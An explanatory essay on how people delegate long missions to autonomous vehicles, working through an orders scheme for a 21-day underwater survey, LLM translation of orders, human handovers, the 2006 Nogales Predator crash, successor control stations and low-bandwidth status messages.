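The shortest instruction is a goal, a state of the world that the supervisor wants, such as a finished chart by day 21. The robot may use any means available, choosing its own route, speed and order of work, but must report if it can't reach the goal. NASA plans to give almost this much freedom to three small Moon rovers, due to launch in late 2026. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Exploring the Moon Will Require Rovers That Can Think for Themselves*, they will have a single instruction, to work out among themselves how to explore a patch of ground, and roughly two weeks to do it. A goal fails when the robot reaches it in a way the supervisor would have ruled out. For example, an AUV whose only goal was a finished chart could meet it by classifying every doubtful echo as a boulder.

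A plan is a series of actions, perhaps with conditions on their order. For Miller, the robot must follow the plan "regardless of outcome", or report that it can't. A full plan leaves the robot almost nothing to decide, but it takes the most work to write because the writer has to foresee every step. A partial plan fixes some steps and leaves the robot to fill in the rest. Doherty, Kvarnström and colleagues, in *Research with Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, call the two kinds closed and open delegation. Their group, which flies uncrewed helicopters at Linköping University in Sweden, writes any delegation as Delegate(A, B, task, constraints). A gives B a task, consisting of a goal and possibly a plan, to carry out within the constraints. The robot decides more for itself when the plan is less detailed and the constraints are fewer. Plans fail when conditions change and the robot keeps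 following steps that no longer serve the goal.

Negative constraints are actions or states to avoid, such as a closed area or a maximum depth. They are easy to write and to test in a simulator. The robot is free to do anything else, which is also a weakness because no list of bans is complete. A team might ban the vehicle from entering a shipping lane but forget to ban it from surfacing under a moored ship. Miller asks the robot to avoid a forbidden state "if possible" and otherwise to report, so a ban is absolute only if the writer states that in the order. The writer also has to rank the bans in case the vehicle can't obey them all.

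With a positive constraint, which Miller also calls a stipulation, the supervisor names something that every plan must include, such as a particular recovery point, and the robot plans everything else around it. One stipulation restricts the robot only a little, but a dozen can leave it with no choices, and somebody has to check that they are compatible. In Miller's example, an operator stipulates targets that are too far away for the aircraft's fuel.

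Priorities, or a policy, suit supervisors who have no single end state in mind, or who must write long in advance for circumstances that nobody can list. The supervisor assigns values to different outcomes, and the robot tries to get the highest total. Miller and his colleagues built a system like this to allocate bandwidth on a battlefield network. A commander might give any request for weather information a value of 0.2, but 0.8 if it belongs to the reconnaissance task and concerns one satellite's data for one division. The software checks each request against the commander's statements, starting with the most specific, and uses the value from the first statement that matches. This method leaves the robot the most difficult choices and is the hardest to write, because people have to put numbers on things they may never have compared. Mistakes in those numbers are also hard to spot, because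 the robot can add up the values correctly and still pursue the wrong outcome.

Under each of the first four methods, the robot must report when it can't comply. That works with a live link, but a survey vehicle that finds at hour 170 that it can't follow its plan may be unable to reach anyone until hour 192. Only priorities require no such report, because the robot can always look for the best total still available. An order for a mission without a live link therefore depends heavily on its priorities, which people find the hardest part to write.

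### Calling a play

Writing all this from scratch for every mission would be slow, so Miller borrowed the idea of a playbook from team sports. Each play has a name, a goal and a limited range of ways to reach that goal. In his prototype for uncrewed combat aircraft, the operator first chooses one of three mission types, such as "Airfield Denial". The software already stores the stages of such a mission (approach, attack and return), so the operator only has to enter a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" to have an automated planner fill in the details, or open any stage and specify more, such as whether the aircraft approach in formation. If the planner can't find a workable plan within the operator's limits, it reports this. In extreme cases, five selections were enough to produce a viable plan for several aircraft.

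A survey team could have a play called "wide-area survey", with the dive, the parallel lines, the daily surfacing and the return built in. The team would supply the area and the recovery point, then adjust the play where this mission differs from the usual one. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller (2014) explains that calling a play takes moments and each further instruction adds time. Negotiating or reviewing the resulting plan takes longest, but it gives the supervisor a better understanding of what the subordinate will do. That understanding is worth a day of review before a mission with three weeks of no contact.

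A short name works only because both sides share many assumptions behind it. Miller points out that a football captain never has to tell players not to shoot their opponents. He calls these unspoken rules and priorities the "backplane", and a machine has only as much of it as engineers have put in, such as a rule to fly home when the signal drops. A surveyor who hears "wide-area survey" assumes the vehicle will go round a fishing net, but it will do so only if someone has programmed it to recognise and avoid nets. Miller accepts that mixing explicit and assumed orders will sometimes produce surprises.

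These two papers support playbooks mostly by argument. *Delegation Architectures* describes proof-of-concept systems, each covering only some of the five methods, and Miller acknowledges that he had not yet been able to run rigorous human trials to test whether performance improved.

### An order for the 21-day survey

Suppose the team wants the chart in order to choose a route for a cable. The area needs 80 parallel lines, and the last 20 lie in the corridor that the cable company prefers, which is also nearest the recovery point. Each line takes five hours. Four lines a day take 20 hours, surfacing takes one, and the remaining three allow six second looks, of half an hour each, at doubtful contacts. Day 21 is for the return. A short order using all five methods might read:

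| Method | Clause |
|---|---|
| Goal | By hour 504, produce a chart of the area with every contact classified, so that the team can choose a safe cable route. |
| Partial plan | Run lines 1 to 80 in order, four a day. Take up to six second looks a day. Choose the direction of each line and the path between lines. |
| Negative constraints | Do not leave the area before day 21. Do not go within 5 metres of the seabed. Do not let the battery fall below 20 per cent. |
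| Positive constraints | Surface for an hour at 06:00 each day. Overlap neighbouring sonar strips by 20 per cent. Be at the recovery point at hour 504. |
| Priorities | If the plan becomes impossible, earn as many points as you can without breaking a constraint: 10 for a corridor line, 3 for any other line, 1 for a second look. |

A real order would add contingency rules for leaks, lost links and other faults.

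For seven days everything goes to plan, and the vehicle finishes 28 lines. Then a current starts to flow along the lines at half the vehicle's speed through the water. A line against the current takes ten hours and a line with it takes three hours and 20 minutes, so the average is six hours and 40 minutes. The vehicle can now run three lines a day instead of four. In the 13 survey days left it can complete 39 of the remaining 52 lines, so it has to drop 13.

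With the plan alone, the vehicle would continue in numbered order until it ran out of time at line 67, missing 13 of the 20 corridor lines, which the team wanted most. Because a corridor line earns 10 points and any other line earns 3, the vehicle instead does the whole corridor and drops 13 lines elsewhere. The constraints rule out other solutions. The vehicle can't extend the mission, because it must be at the recovery point at hour 504, and it can't save an hour a day by staying submerged. Spacing the remaining strips so that they only touched would cut the 52 lines to 42 and nearly solve the problem, but the overlap clause forbids it.

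The order leaves open which 19 of the 32 ordinary lines the vehicle should run, because each earns 3 points. It could run the ones beside the corridor, which would give the team a fallback route, or spread them out to sample the whole area. A surveyor might think the stated purpose favours the first choice, but a planner that only adds up points can't use the purpose.

A less obvious gap is whether the limit of six second looks a day, which is part of the plan, still applies after the plan has become impossible. If it does, the vehicle runs 19 ordinary lines and takes 78 second looks. If the limit lapses with the rest of the plan, the points strongly favour second looks, because an ordinary line earns 3 points and a look earns 1, but a line takes as long as 13 looks. If one contact in five is doubtful, the vehicle would look again at all 118 doubtful contacts it found and run only 16 ordinary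 lines. Its score would rise from 335 to 366, but three more strips of seabed would go unmapped. The team chose those points because a line seemed three times as important as a look, and forgot how much longer a line takes.

The vehicle can send these questions when it next surfaces, and the team can reply with new instructions. Until then, or longer if the contact window fails, it has only the order to work from.

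### How intent takes shape on Mars

Even careful people can leave gaps like these, because they often don't know exactly what they want until they have compared the options. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, saw this in rover mission planning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). They interviewed ten people for about ten hours in total. Six had worked on both the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers and four on Curiosity alone. Seven had coordinated between groups, five had done engineering work, and several had held more than one role.

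The teams plan at three scales. A tactical plan fixes every activity for the next planning cycle, often a single day; a longer-term plan covers the next three to five Martian days; and a strategic plan sets milestones for the next two or three months. Scientists begin with rough ideas of what they might observe and how much power and time they will have. Engineers run simulations and tell them which observations are feasible and how many will fit. The scientists then compare the possible plans and argue about them, giving up some observations and asking for others, and they become clearer about what they want with each round.

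This takes a lot of work by people who link the science and engineering sides. About 40 per cent of the quotations that the researchers coded concerned these people, and one interviewee spoke of working out "how to translate the science into intent". The missions created some of these coordinating jobs only after months of operations had shown the need. Chan and colleagues conclude that much research on planning software is based on the false assumption that operators can state their intent perfectly in advance.

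Ten interviews can't show how common each difficulty is, and the share of quotations about a difficulty measures how much people talked about it, not how much it mattered. The researchers also didn't test an autonomous planner. But the process they describe makes it fairly clear that when a team uploads only the final plan, the commands include the chosen activities without the reasons for them, the rejected options, or the conditions under which the team would have chosen differently. If a rover has to drop one of two observations, for example, the commands don't record that the scientists agreed to the second only because there was power to spare. This does limited harm while people replan every day or so, but it would do more on a three-week survey.

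JPL has tried sending more of the reasoning to the rover. *Pathogen* (Russino, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype onboard planner built to explore how operators could convey intent. In JPL's Self-Reliant Rovers project, scientists describe the geological features that interest them. The rover searches its panoramas for matches and proposes follow-up observations, and the campaign can count as fulfilled after a set number of good ones. The rover could still reach that number without giving the scientists what they wanted, if the good observations are all of much the same rock.

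### Letting operators change the weights

People who refine their intent during a mission may also need to adjust their priorities. Planning software usually ranks plans with an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a score. The points in the survey order are a simple example. Designers normally fix the formula's weights in advance, but Clare, Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let operators change them during a mission. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, they thought that choosing from a fixed set of plays might be too limiting when events move fast.

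Thirty students and researchers, only one of them with military experience, each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for ten hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The planner could weigh five goals: covering the area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. One group had a fixed objective function. A second could make one goal at a time the top priority, and a third could select any combination. Everyone did two 20-minute missions, one with constant instructions and one with instructions that changed every five minutes.

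Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, tracking time or hostile targets destroyed. People who could tick several priorities answered more questions about the situation correctly than the other groups, and they rated their performance and confidence higher. Those limited to one priority found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the main instruction. But they changed the settings an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 in the tick-box group, and the only three people who destroyed a target when the rules forbade it were in this one-priority group.

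Clare and colleagues suggest that this kind of control can help build trust, but they did not measure trust directly. They asked about confidence and about satisfaction with the planner's plans, and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups. One person in the tick-box group complained of having to "trick it into doing things". An earlier study they cite is closer to the survey, because its six participants planned before the mission rather than during it. They trusted the planner's solutions more when they could adjust the weights. But their plans scored better on mission time and target value when they couldn't, probably because with adjustable weights they also considered risks that the official score ignored. The fact that operators like adjustable weights is therefore weak evidence that the resulting orders are better.

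### Orders in ordinary language

A team might prefer to write its order in plain English and have a language model translate it. For a long mission, the translation must produce something people can inspect, such as a list of steps or a behaviour tree. A behaviour tree is a branching structure of small tasks and conditions that the vehicle's software works through during the mission. A person can follow one branch to see, for instance, what the vehicle will do if its sonar fails.

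In *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning*, Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues (2025) combine a large language model with reinforcement learning for inspecting ships' hulls. An operator types an instruction such as "inspect the port side of the hull", and the model turns it into structured tasks. The researchers tested this in simulation with controlled queries. Their behaviour-tree software was unfinished, so they set up the mission phases by hand, and they don't report how often the translation was right. Their lake trial with a real vehicle tested formation keeping.

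Some systems also give a reason for the plan. In *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (2025), the output for a port inspection is a sequence of moves and recordings, with the explanation that this order minimises the distance travelled. This kind of explanation could help the survey team, because "shortest distance" would alert them that the model had overlooked the cable corridor. But the explanation is also just text from the model, and may not describe how the plan was produced.

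Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, asked three language models whether a simulated vehicle could inspect a structure and test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. The models had a database of what the vehicle could do and what each kind of mission required. Testing anodes requires a mechanical arm. When the vehicle had no arm, the best model, GPT-OSS, correctly answered in all five runs that only part of the mission was possible. Without the list of mission requirements, it was right in two of five runs, and the typical error was to judge the whole mission possible. With a fully equipped vehicle, however, the two weaker models did worse when they had the list.

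GPT-OSS also wrote a workable plan in every run for a simple inspection, but in only two of five runs when the mission included anode testing. At the 95 per cent confidence level used for failure-free sea trials, even five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55 per cent. For a fault-free execution test, the researchers picked one good plan and had the models carry it out with an operator ready to correct them, which the survey team won't be able to do while the robot is under water.

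A wrong translation can look reasonable. For example, GPT-OSS sometimes classified a request to "identify anodes which can then be tested" as an inspection without any testing. The researchers suspect that it reasoned too much about the wording. But the request is ambiguous because it doesn't specify who does the testing or when, and a human contractor might have read it the same way.

A plan can also look right but fail to run. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) scores plans for a drone and a boat working together in simulation, for correctness and for whether the vehicles could execute them. On the harder tasks, Gemini's plans averaged 82 for correctness, but only about 70 per cent ran successfully. The models in these two tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher. The anode request would still be ambiguous, because the ambiguity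 comes from its English wording.

### Checking the robot's reading before launch

Different mistakes need different checks. Ordinary software can reject a plan with a missing step or an impossible command, and checking the plan against a list of the vehicle's equipment can reveal tasks the vehicle can't perform. A simulator can show that a plan is dangerous or too long. None of these checks will catch a valid, safe plan that differs from what the team meant.

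The most advanced real case comes from Mars. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, for which an AI model chose the waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, by Anthropic, the company that made the model, adds that rover drivers reviewed the route and made minor changes. They divided the route more finely at a narrow passage, where ground-level images that the model had not received gave a clearer view of the sand ripples beside it. This seems to conflict with JPL's statement that the model used the same imagery as human planners. On Anthropic's account, the review was useful partly because the drivers had information that the model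 lacked.

Doherty and colleagues provide a reason for adding a check of understanding. In their formal definition, delegation succeeds only if the robot can do the task, has adopted the goal, and shares with the person a mutual belief that all this is so. Their software tests the first condition by examining sensors, fuel and schedules. For the last one, the team needs something back from the robot. Miller imagines a machine that answers a risky order with "I can do that but I may not come back". A survey team could go further and run a check like this:

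1. The planning software restates the order from the file that the vehicle will actually use. The restatement covers a normal day, the things the vehicle will never do, and what it will give up first.
2. The team picks some changed conditions, such as a strong current or a lost day. Each member writes down what the vehicle should do before seeing the answer.
3. The software simulates each case and lists which lines, looks and surfacings it would keep.
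4. The team investigates every difference, corrects the order and runs all the cases again.

In the survey's current case, the simulation might return the full corridor, 16 ordinary lines and 118 second looks. Someone who expected 19 ordinary lines would ask why and find that the limit on second looks had lapsed with the plan. The team could move the limit into the negative constraints and add a rule to run the ordinary lines nearest the corridor first. If two team members had written down different answers, the check would have revealed a disagreement about the mission itself, which is better settled on land.

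The restatement should come from the final plan file through a fixed template, or from a separate program. If the model that translated the order also writes the restatement, it may repeat the original English convincingly while the file contains something else. The formal definition by Doherty and colleagues provides a reason for such a check, but no estimate of how many misreadings it would catch. That number depends heavily on the cases the team chooses, so some are worth generating at random in the simulator.

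## Handing the mission over

After checking its order, the team must load it onto the vehicle and launch the vehicle into the water. Over the next three weeks, several people will take charge of the mission in turn. Each change is a handover, the transfer of a mission to the robot or from one person to another. A complete handover transfers control (the ability to command the vehicle), responsibility for what happens, and the background knowledge a person needs to use that control well.

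Control, responsibility and knowledge often don't pass together. When the AUV dives, it takes control of its own movements, but a person ashore is still responsible for it, and much of what the planners know stays in their heads. A duty officer who goes home without mentioning an odd battery reading has handed over control and responsibility but not that knowledge. *Tool*, a training page on handoffs from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists unclear responsibility, and doubt about exactly when authority passes, as major contributors to medical error. The same doubt could easily arise in a survey team. Nobody can send the vehicle a command for 23 hours a day, so there is no visible sign if two people each believe the other has the watch.

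### Four transfers in one survey

| Transfer | What must pass across | Who answers for the mission afterwards | How the receiver confirms acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners to launch crew | The final order file, the reasons behind it, and the conditions for calling off the launch | The launch leader | The leader compares the file's checksum with the planners' copy and signs for it |
| Launch crew to robot | The order, the correct time and position, and contingency rules that suit this stretch of water | The duty officer ashore | The vehicle returns the checksum of the order it has loaded, and the duty officer accepts the watch by radio |
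| One watch to the next | The vehicle's last known state, doubts, and decisions not yet made | The incoming duty officer | The incoming officer sums up the situation aloud and logs the time |
| Robot to recovery crew | Position, remaining battery, faults, and whether the motor can still start | The recovery leader | The crew disable the motor, secure the vehicle and tell the duty officer |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and the code almost certainly changes if the file does. A matching checksum shows that the vehicle has the right order, but not that it will interpret the order as the team intended. The rehearsal before launch is meant to test that.

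The launch crew need the planners' reasons as well as the order file, because the file doesn't record why the planners chose a particular surfacing time. Suppose bad weather delays the launch by 12 hours. If the planners chose 06:00 because fishing boats work the area in the afternoon, the crew should keep that time and shorten the first dive. If 06:00 was merely convenient, the crew can move every window by 12 hours.

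At launch, the vehicle takes control, but the launch leader hands responsibility to the duty officer ashore, because a machine cannot be held accountable for a lost season or a fouled fishing net. The leader and the officer should agree on the exact moment of handover, such as the vehicle's first dive below 10 metres, and the officer should be on the radio when it comes. Recovery reverses the transfer, but the duty officer remains responsible until the recovery leader reports the vehicle secure, even if it is floating within sight of the ship. Questions about what the vehicle found can wait for the debriefing.

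### How people hand over dangerous work

Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, compared handovers in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They listed 21 strategies, then searched notes from 422 hours of earlier observation for signs of each. The original observers analysed their own notes, and a second person who knew the setting checked their conclusions.

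They found 19 of the 21 strategies in at least one setting. All the handovers they observed were spoken and face to face, and typically lasted one to 15 minutes. The people arriving could usually see the state of the system for themselves. Nuclear operators reviewed the control panels and alarms, and ambulance dispatchers glanced at a live map. The survey's duty officer can't do this, because the newest information on the screen dates from the last surfacing. Practices that don't depend on a live display therefore matter more.

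One of these is passing on opinions as well as facts. In every shuttle handover the researchers observed, the outgoing controller explained the team's position on possible changes to the plan, such as keeping a power unit with a hydraulic leak off during re-entry. The new controller could then defend the recommendation if somebody reopened the question. Survey teams need this even more, since they may discuss a change at noon but can't send it until the next morning, when somebody else is on duty.

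Mission control also kept two people on call each day and gave them daily 15-minute updates so they could take over quickly. Patterson and Woods (2001), in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, studied 16 shift changes during one shuttle mission. They stress that the updates relied heavily on what the incoming person already knew, and that a missing update could leave a controller unprepared. A survey team is unlikely to keep a battery engineer and a sonar specialist on watch for 21 days, but it can call them for 15 minutes after each window.

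Shuttle controllers' shifts overlapped for an hour so that the outgoing controller could correct the incoming controller's misunderstandings. Controllers also postponed a handover when they were unsure about the system, once for several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault. For the survey, this suggests not changing the watch during a contact window or while the vehicle is overdue.

Questions also matter in a handover because they can expose errors. Of 75 questions people asked during the shuttle handovers, eight were attempts to catch an error, such as "Do you know that for sure?" If the robot has been silent, the person handing over will often have to answer no.

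Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any of these strategies reduces mistakes, and the observers may have missed some practices because they had taken their notes for other purposes. *Passing the Baton*, by Parke, Hobbs and Kanki, reports an experiment in which 50 people replaced "corroded" nuts and washers on eight bolts in ten-minute shifts. Nobody could finish a repair in one shift, so each person had five minutes to hand the work to the next. With written notes alone, an average of 6.2 of the eight bolts ended up wrong. Adding a face-to-face talk reduced this to 3.5, a video to 3.6 and an audio recording to 4. People limited to paper wrote much more than the others, but they did no better than people who left no message and could only arrange the parts on the bench, who averaged 4.8 wrong bolts.

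Recordings did nearly as well as conversation, so Parke and colleagues suspected that tone and gesture had helped more than the chance to ask questions. Their volunteers were not technicians, and a ten-minute shift with a box of bolts is very different from a night watch. Still, a survey team that relies on a longer form to make up for not talking has some reason to worry.

### A one-page watch handover

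The survey team could combine a short sheet with a conversation, or with a voice recording if the two officers can't meet. This example is set on day nine, the day after the strong current in the previous section's example began, and the team has already corrected the gaps in its order. Watches change at 09:00 and 21:00, well outside the 06:00 window.

| Entry | Day 9, 21:00 (hour 207) |
|---|---|
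| Last confirmed state | Vehicle's message at 06:00 today (hour 192): 30 lines complete, another two-thirds run. Battery 70%. No faults. 383 contacts classified. |
| Expected state now | Estimate only: 32 lines complete, 33rd under way. Battery 68%. |
| Open doubts | Will the current last? Battery is heading for 21% at recovery, and the limit is 20%. Twice as many contacts as before are coming back as boulders: new seabed or noisy sonar? |
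| Decisions pending | Drop the 20% overlap between strips? Keeping it costs 13 lines, dropping it about 4. Survey leader decides by 05:00. Outgoing watch would keep it, because position errors could leave gaps between strips. |
| Next contact window | 06:00 tomorrow (hour 216), for one hour. Expect 34 lines complete and battery at 66%. |
| What silence would mean | One missed window: about 5% chance that the vehicle is lost. Two in a row: 36%. Three: 85%. No link trouble so far. |
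| Watch accepted | Both names, the time, and the incoming officer's own summary of the main doubt. |

The sheet separates the confirmed state from the expected one because they are easy to confuse on a screen. Tracking software can keep moving a vehicle's icon along its planned line all night, even if nobody has heard from the vehicle since morning. At the 21:00 handover, the incoming officer should read the original 06:00 message, because the night watch took it and the outgoing officer knows it only from the log.

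Patterson and colleagues saw nobody repeat information back or give it in a fixed order, so those two features of this sheet go beyond what they observed. But Parke and colleagues suggest training people to repeat what they have heard, partly because the people handing over in their experiment asked only one question each on average.

The percentages for silence depend on two assumptions. One is that the vehicle has a 0.5 per cent chance of being lost on any given day, or about 10 per cent over the mission. The other is that a healthy vehicle misses one window in ten because of waves or a poor satellite link. After one missed window, the chance that it is lost is

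0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1) ≈ 5%

The same reasoning gives 36 per cent after two misses and 85 per cent after three. But it assumes that ordinary misses are independent. A broken antenna would make a healthy vehicle miss every window, so both figures are probably too high, and any earlier link trouble should be listed on the sheet.

### The crash near Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, about 17 minutes after its pilot switched control from one console to another (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Brief of Accident*, 2007).

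US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and a pilot from General Atomics, its manufacturer, was flying it from a ground station in Sierra Vista. The station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. A lever on the pilot's console kept the engine's fuel on when pushed forward and cut it off when in the middle. The matching lever on the camera console adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. If the pilot moved control to the camera console, its lever became the fuel lever.

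The pilot took over from a colleague at 03:00 after a briefing he described as normal, with nothing changed. Soon afterwards his console froze, and he decided to switch to the other one. The checklist required him to match the levers first and to have a pilot in each seat. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist.

Control moved at 03:32:57. Four seconds later the display showed an engine-out warning. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. He and a technician shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link procedure, in which the aircraft climbs and follows a stored route until somebody regains contact. Without an engine it could only glide. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight and hit a hillside at about 03:50. Nobody was hurt, though NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the customs agency,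 puts the crash site within 100 yards of a house.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. A trainee official at the customs agency had orally approved the pilot on condition that an instructor was in the ground station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp. The pilot's training record showed that he had not completed the modules on ground and airborne handovers.

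The investigation found many problems besides the pilot's haste. The log listed 16 console lockups since the previous December. Before this flight, a technician had dealt with one by swapping processor cards between the consoles. The NTSB pointed out that this could simply move the fault to the backup. Every warning used the same tone, and the camera console's main display did not show engine data. The camera console had not frozen, and the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly. A US Coast Guard crew had restarted a similar aircraft's engine in 2004, after a switch between consoles cut off its fuel.

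Other information was not passed on either. The pilot who set up the flight had entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, which suited the area around take-off, but nobody raised it when the aircraft later needed a higher setting. Air traffic controllers expected the aircraft to fly home at 15,000 feet, and the customs agency had not told them it had revised its lost-link routes. The altitude setting made little difference that night because the engine was off, but it could have caused trouble on another flight.

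A survey team could make a mistake similar to the one at Nogales, even though that case involved a live link and a pilot at the controls. Suppose the main shore computer fails on day 12, and the duty officer connects a spare laptop that still holds the order from day 1. If the laptop automatically sends that order at the next window, it will erase 11 days of corrections, and the error might go unnoticed until the following surfacing. After Nogales, designers proposed blocking a transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions, although the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge the change. A similar safeguard for the survey would require the station to read the order aboard the vehicle first, and would block it from sending anything until an officer had resolved every difference between the two orders.

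### When the controlling station is lost

The Nogales crew still had a working ground station, but a control station can itself be lost if a ship sinks or a shore office burns down. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, from November 2026, raises this problem about a US Navy deployment. In October, acting Navy secretary Hung Cao had announced that the strike group of the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt had sailed with a large USV, the first carrier group to do so.

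Shephard reports that the Navy had not disclosed the vessel's identity or payload. An unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) identified it as Seahawk, a 42-metre vessel built by Leidos, and Leidos (2026) had already announced in September that Seahawk was operating with the group. A former Leidos executive says in The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* that Seahawk's machinery was designed to run for months without a crew or maintenance, so the vessel could keep sailing long after the people controlling it had left.

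Leidos says that Seahawk can stay under control through alternate communications paths. Those paths help if a radio link fails while the controller is still there, but they don't determine who takes over if the controller is lost. Even who normally controls Seahawk is hard to establish from public reports. A Navy photograph from April, captioned in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026), shows a sailor from a specialist USV division operating Seahawk by local remote control. The Straits Times, citing Leidos, says that the carrier's personnel operated Seahawk during the summer's exercises near Hawaii, but the Leidos release places a different vessel, Sea Hunter, at those exercises.

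Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* adds that in February the Navy's top officer was still working out a command structure for uncrewed systems, and that the Navy did not answer questions about how the deployment would shape its plans for using them. The reports do not say which ship would take over from the controller, how Seahawk would recognise that ship, what Seahawk would do if no ship took over, or who would be responsible for it if it carried weapons. The Navy may well have answers that it keeps secret.

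A robot with several control stations can lose one and still have a controller. NIWC Atlantic's Lightfish had this backup during its Atlantic crossing because several watch floors were in command. But several stations need a rule for which one takes priority.

The survey team can put a successor list in the order before launch, with the shore office first, then the recovery ship, then a partner institute that can only call the vehicle home. The team also has to decide how long the vehicle should wait before it accepts commands from the ship. If ordinary link trouble causes one contact window in ten to be missed, two misses in a row will occur on about one mission in six, and three in a row on about one in sixty. Waiting for three misses makes an unnecessary change of command unlikely, but after a real loss nobody can alter the order for three days.

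The vehicle must then check who sent each message. A standard method is a digital signature. Each station signs its messages with a secret key, and the vehicle uses a matching public key to check who signed them and whether anyone has altered them. The team has to load the successors' public keys before the dive. Each message also needs a number that the vehicle accepts only once, or somebody could record a genuine command to surface and replay it a week later.

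When two stations both hold valid keys, a signature can't show the vehicle which one is in command. Suppose the shore office loses power for four days and the ship takes over. When the power returns, the office's computer could send an old message that undoes the ship's changes. To prevent this, the vehicle can number each period of command. The office commands in period 1 and the ship in period 2, and once period 2 begins, the vehicle rejects anything marked 1. The office can regain command only through a new handover. A captured station's key will still work, so the order should let two other keyholders cancel it together.

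If nobody takes over, the vehicle needs a default action, and the right one depends on the stage of the mission. A US Air Force Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board described an MQ-1B Predator that began to lift its nose without a command during take-off in Afghanistan. The pilot braked and then cut its control link. The aircraft's lost-link program was designed for flight, so it released the brakes, applied full throttle and tried to climb. The aircraft left the runway and struck a barrier wall.

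In its second week, the survey AUV can reasonably continue with its order by default, because it already has instructions and a place to go. That default no longer works at hour 504. If no ship is waiting and the vehicle has 21 per cent of its battery left, it will reach its 20 per cent limit about eight hours later at the same rate of power use. The order should therefore have it stop its motor, float, and send its position at long intervals, and should allow it to use the last 20 per cent to do so.

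## Messages during the mission and when to step in

On most days of the survey no station fails, and the team is in contact with the vehicle only during the hour from 06:00. In that hour the vehicle has to report its position, what it has done and what it has found, and the team may need to correct its order. The link limits how much they can exchange.

### What the links can carry

Radio waves fade quickly in sea water, so a submerged vehicle usually communicates by sound. Kaeli and Singh (2015), in *Online Data Summaries for Semantic Mapping and Anomaly Detection*, put the capacity of an acoustic link at tens of bytes a second, depending on range and other traffic on the channel. Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *NemeSys*, give a typical ceiling of 10 kilobits (1,250 bytes) a second. Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres a second in water, so sending a question to a vehicle 10 kilometres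 away and getting an answer takes at least 13 seconds. Modems that use light are much faster but reach only about 100 metres. Both acoustic and optical links need a ship, buoy or relay nearby, and the survey team has none for most of the three weeks.

At the surface, the vehicle can use a satellite. Thornton, Massot-Campos and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Over-Horizon Awareness of AUV Image Datasets over Low Communication Bandwidths*, give a rate of 2.4 kilobits a second for Iridium, a global network that works with small antennas. Its short messages hold up to 1.96 kilobytes and take about 20 seconds each, so the actual rate is closer to 0.8 kilobits a second. Services such as Starlink offer 10 to 100 megabits a second, but their antennas are half a metre to two metres across and hard to protect against pressure at depth, which makes them easier to carry on a boat than on an AUV.

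An image of 1 megabyte contains 8 million bits. At 5 kilobits a second it takes 1,600 seconds to send, or about 27 minutes, if nothing needs sending twice. Other links give very different times:

| Link | Rate | Time for a 1-megabyte image |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic, at 50 bytes a second | 0.4 kbit/s | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| Acoustic, good conditions | 5 kbit/s | 27 minutes |
| Iridium, in short messages | 0.8 kbit/s | 2 hours 50 minutes |
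| Iridium, at its nominal rate | 2.4 kbit/s | 56 minutes |
| Large satellite antenna | 10,000 kbit/s | Under a second |

The survey vehicle can send at most 180 short messages during its hour at the surface, or about 350 kilobytes, which is a third of one such image. An extra hour at the surface each day would mean about four fewer survey lines over the mission and would expose the vehicle to ships and waves for longer.

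Better coding can shorten image transfers. *Progressively Communicating Rich Telemetry from Autonomous Underwater Vehicles via Relays* describes a system that sends images so that the first part of a file gives a rough picture and later parts sharpen it. An operator can stop the transfer once the picture is clear enough to show that an object is, for example, a boulder.

The team still has to choose which messages to send, and a sensible test is whether somebody might act differently after receiving one. A short status report nearly always passes that test, while a picture of ordinary sand usually doesn't. The status report should go first because bad weather can end a communication window early.

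### A daily status message

A report for the 21-day survey could fit into 424 bytes:

| Part | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Vehicle, message number, version of the order in force, time | 12 |
| State | Position and its likely error, battery now and expected at recovery, fault flags | 18 |
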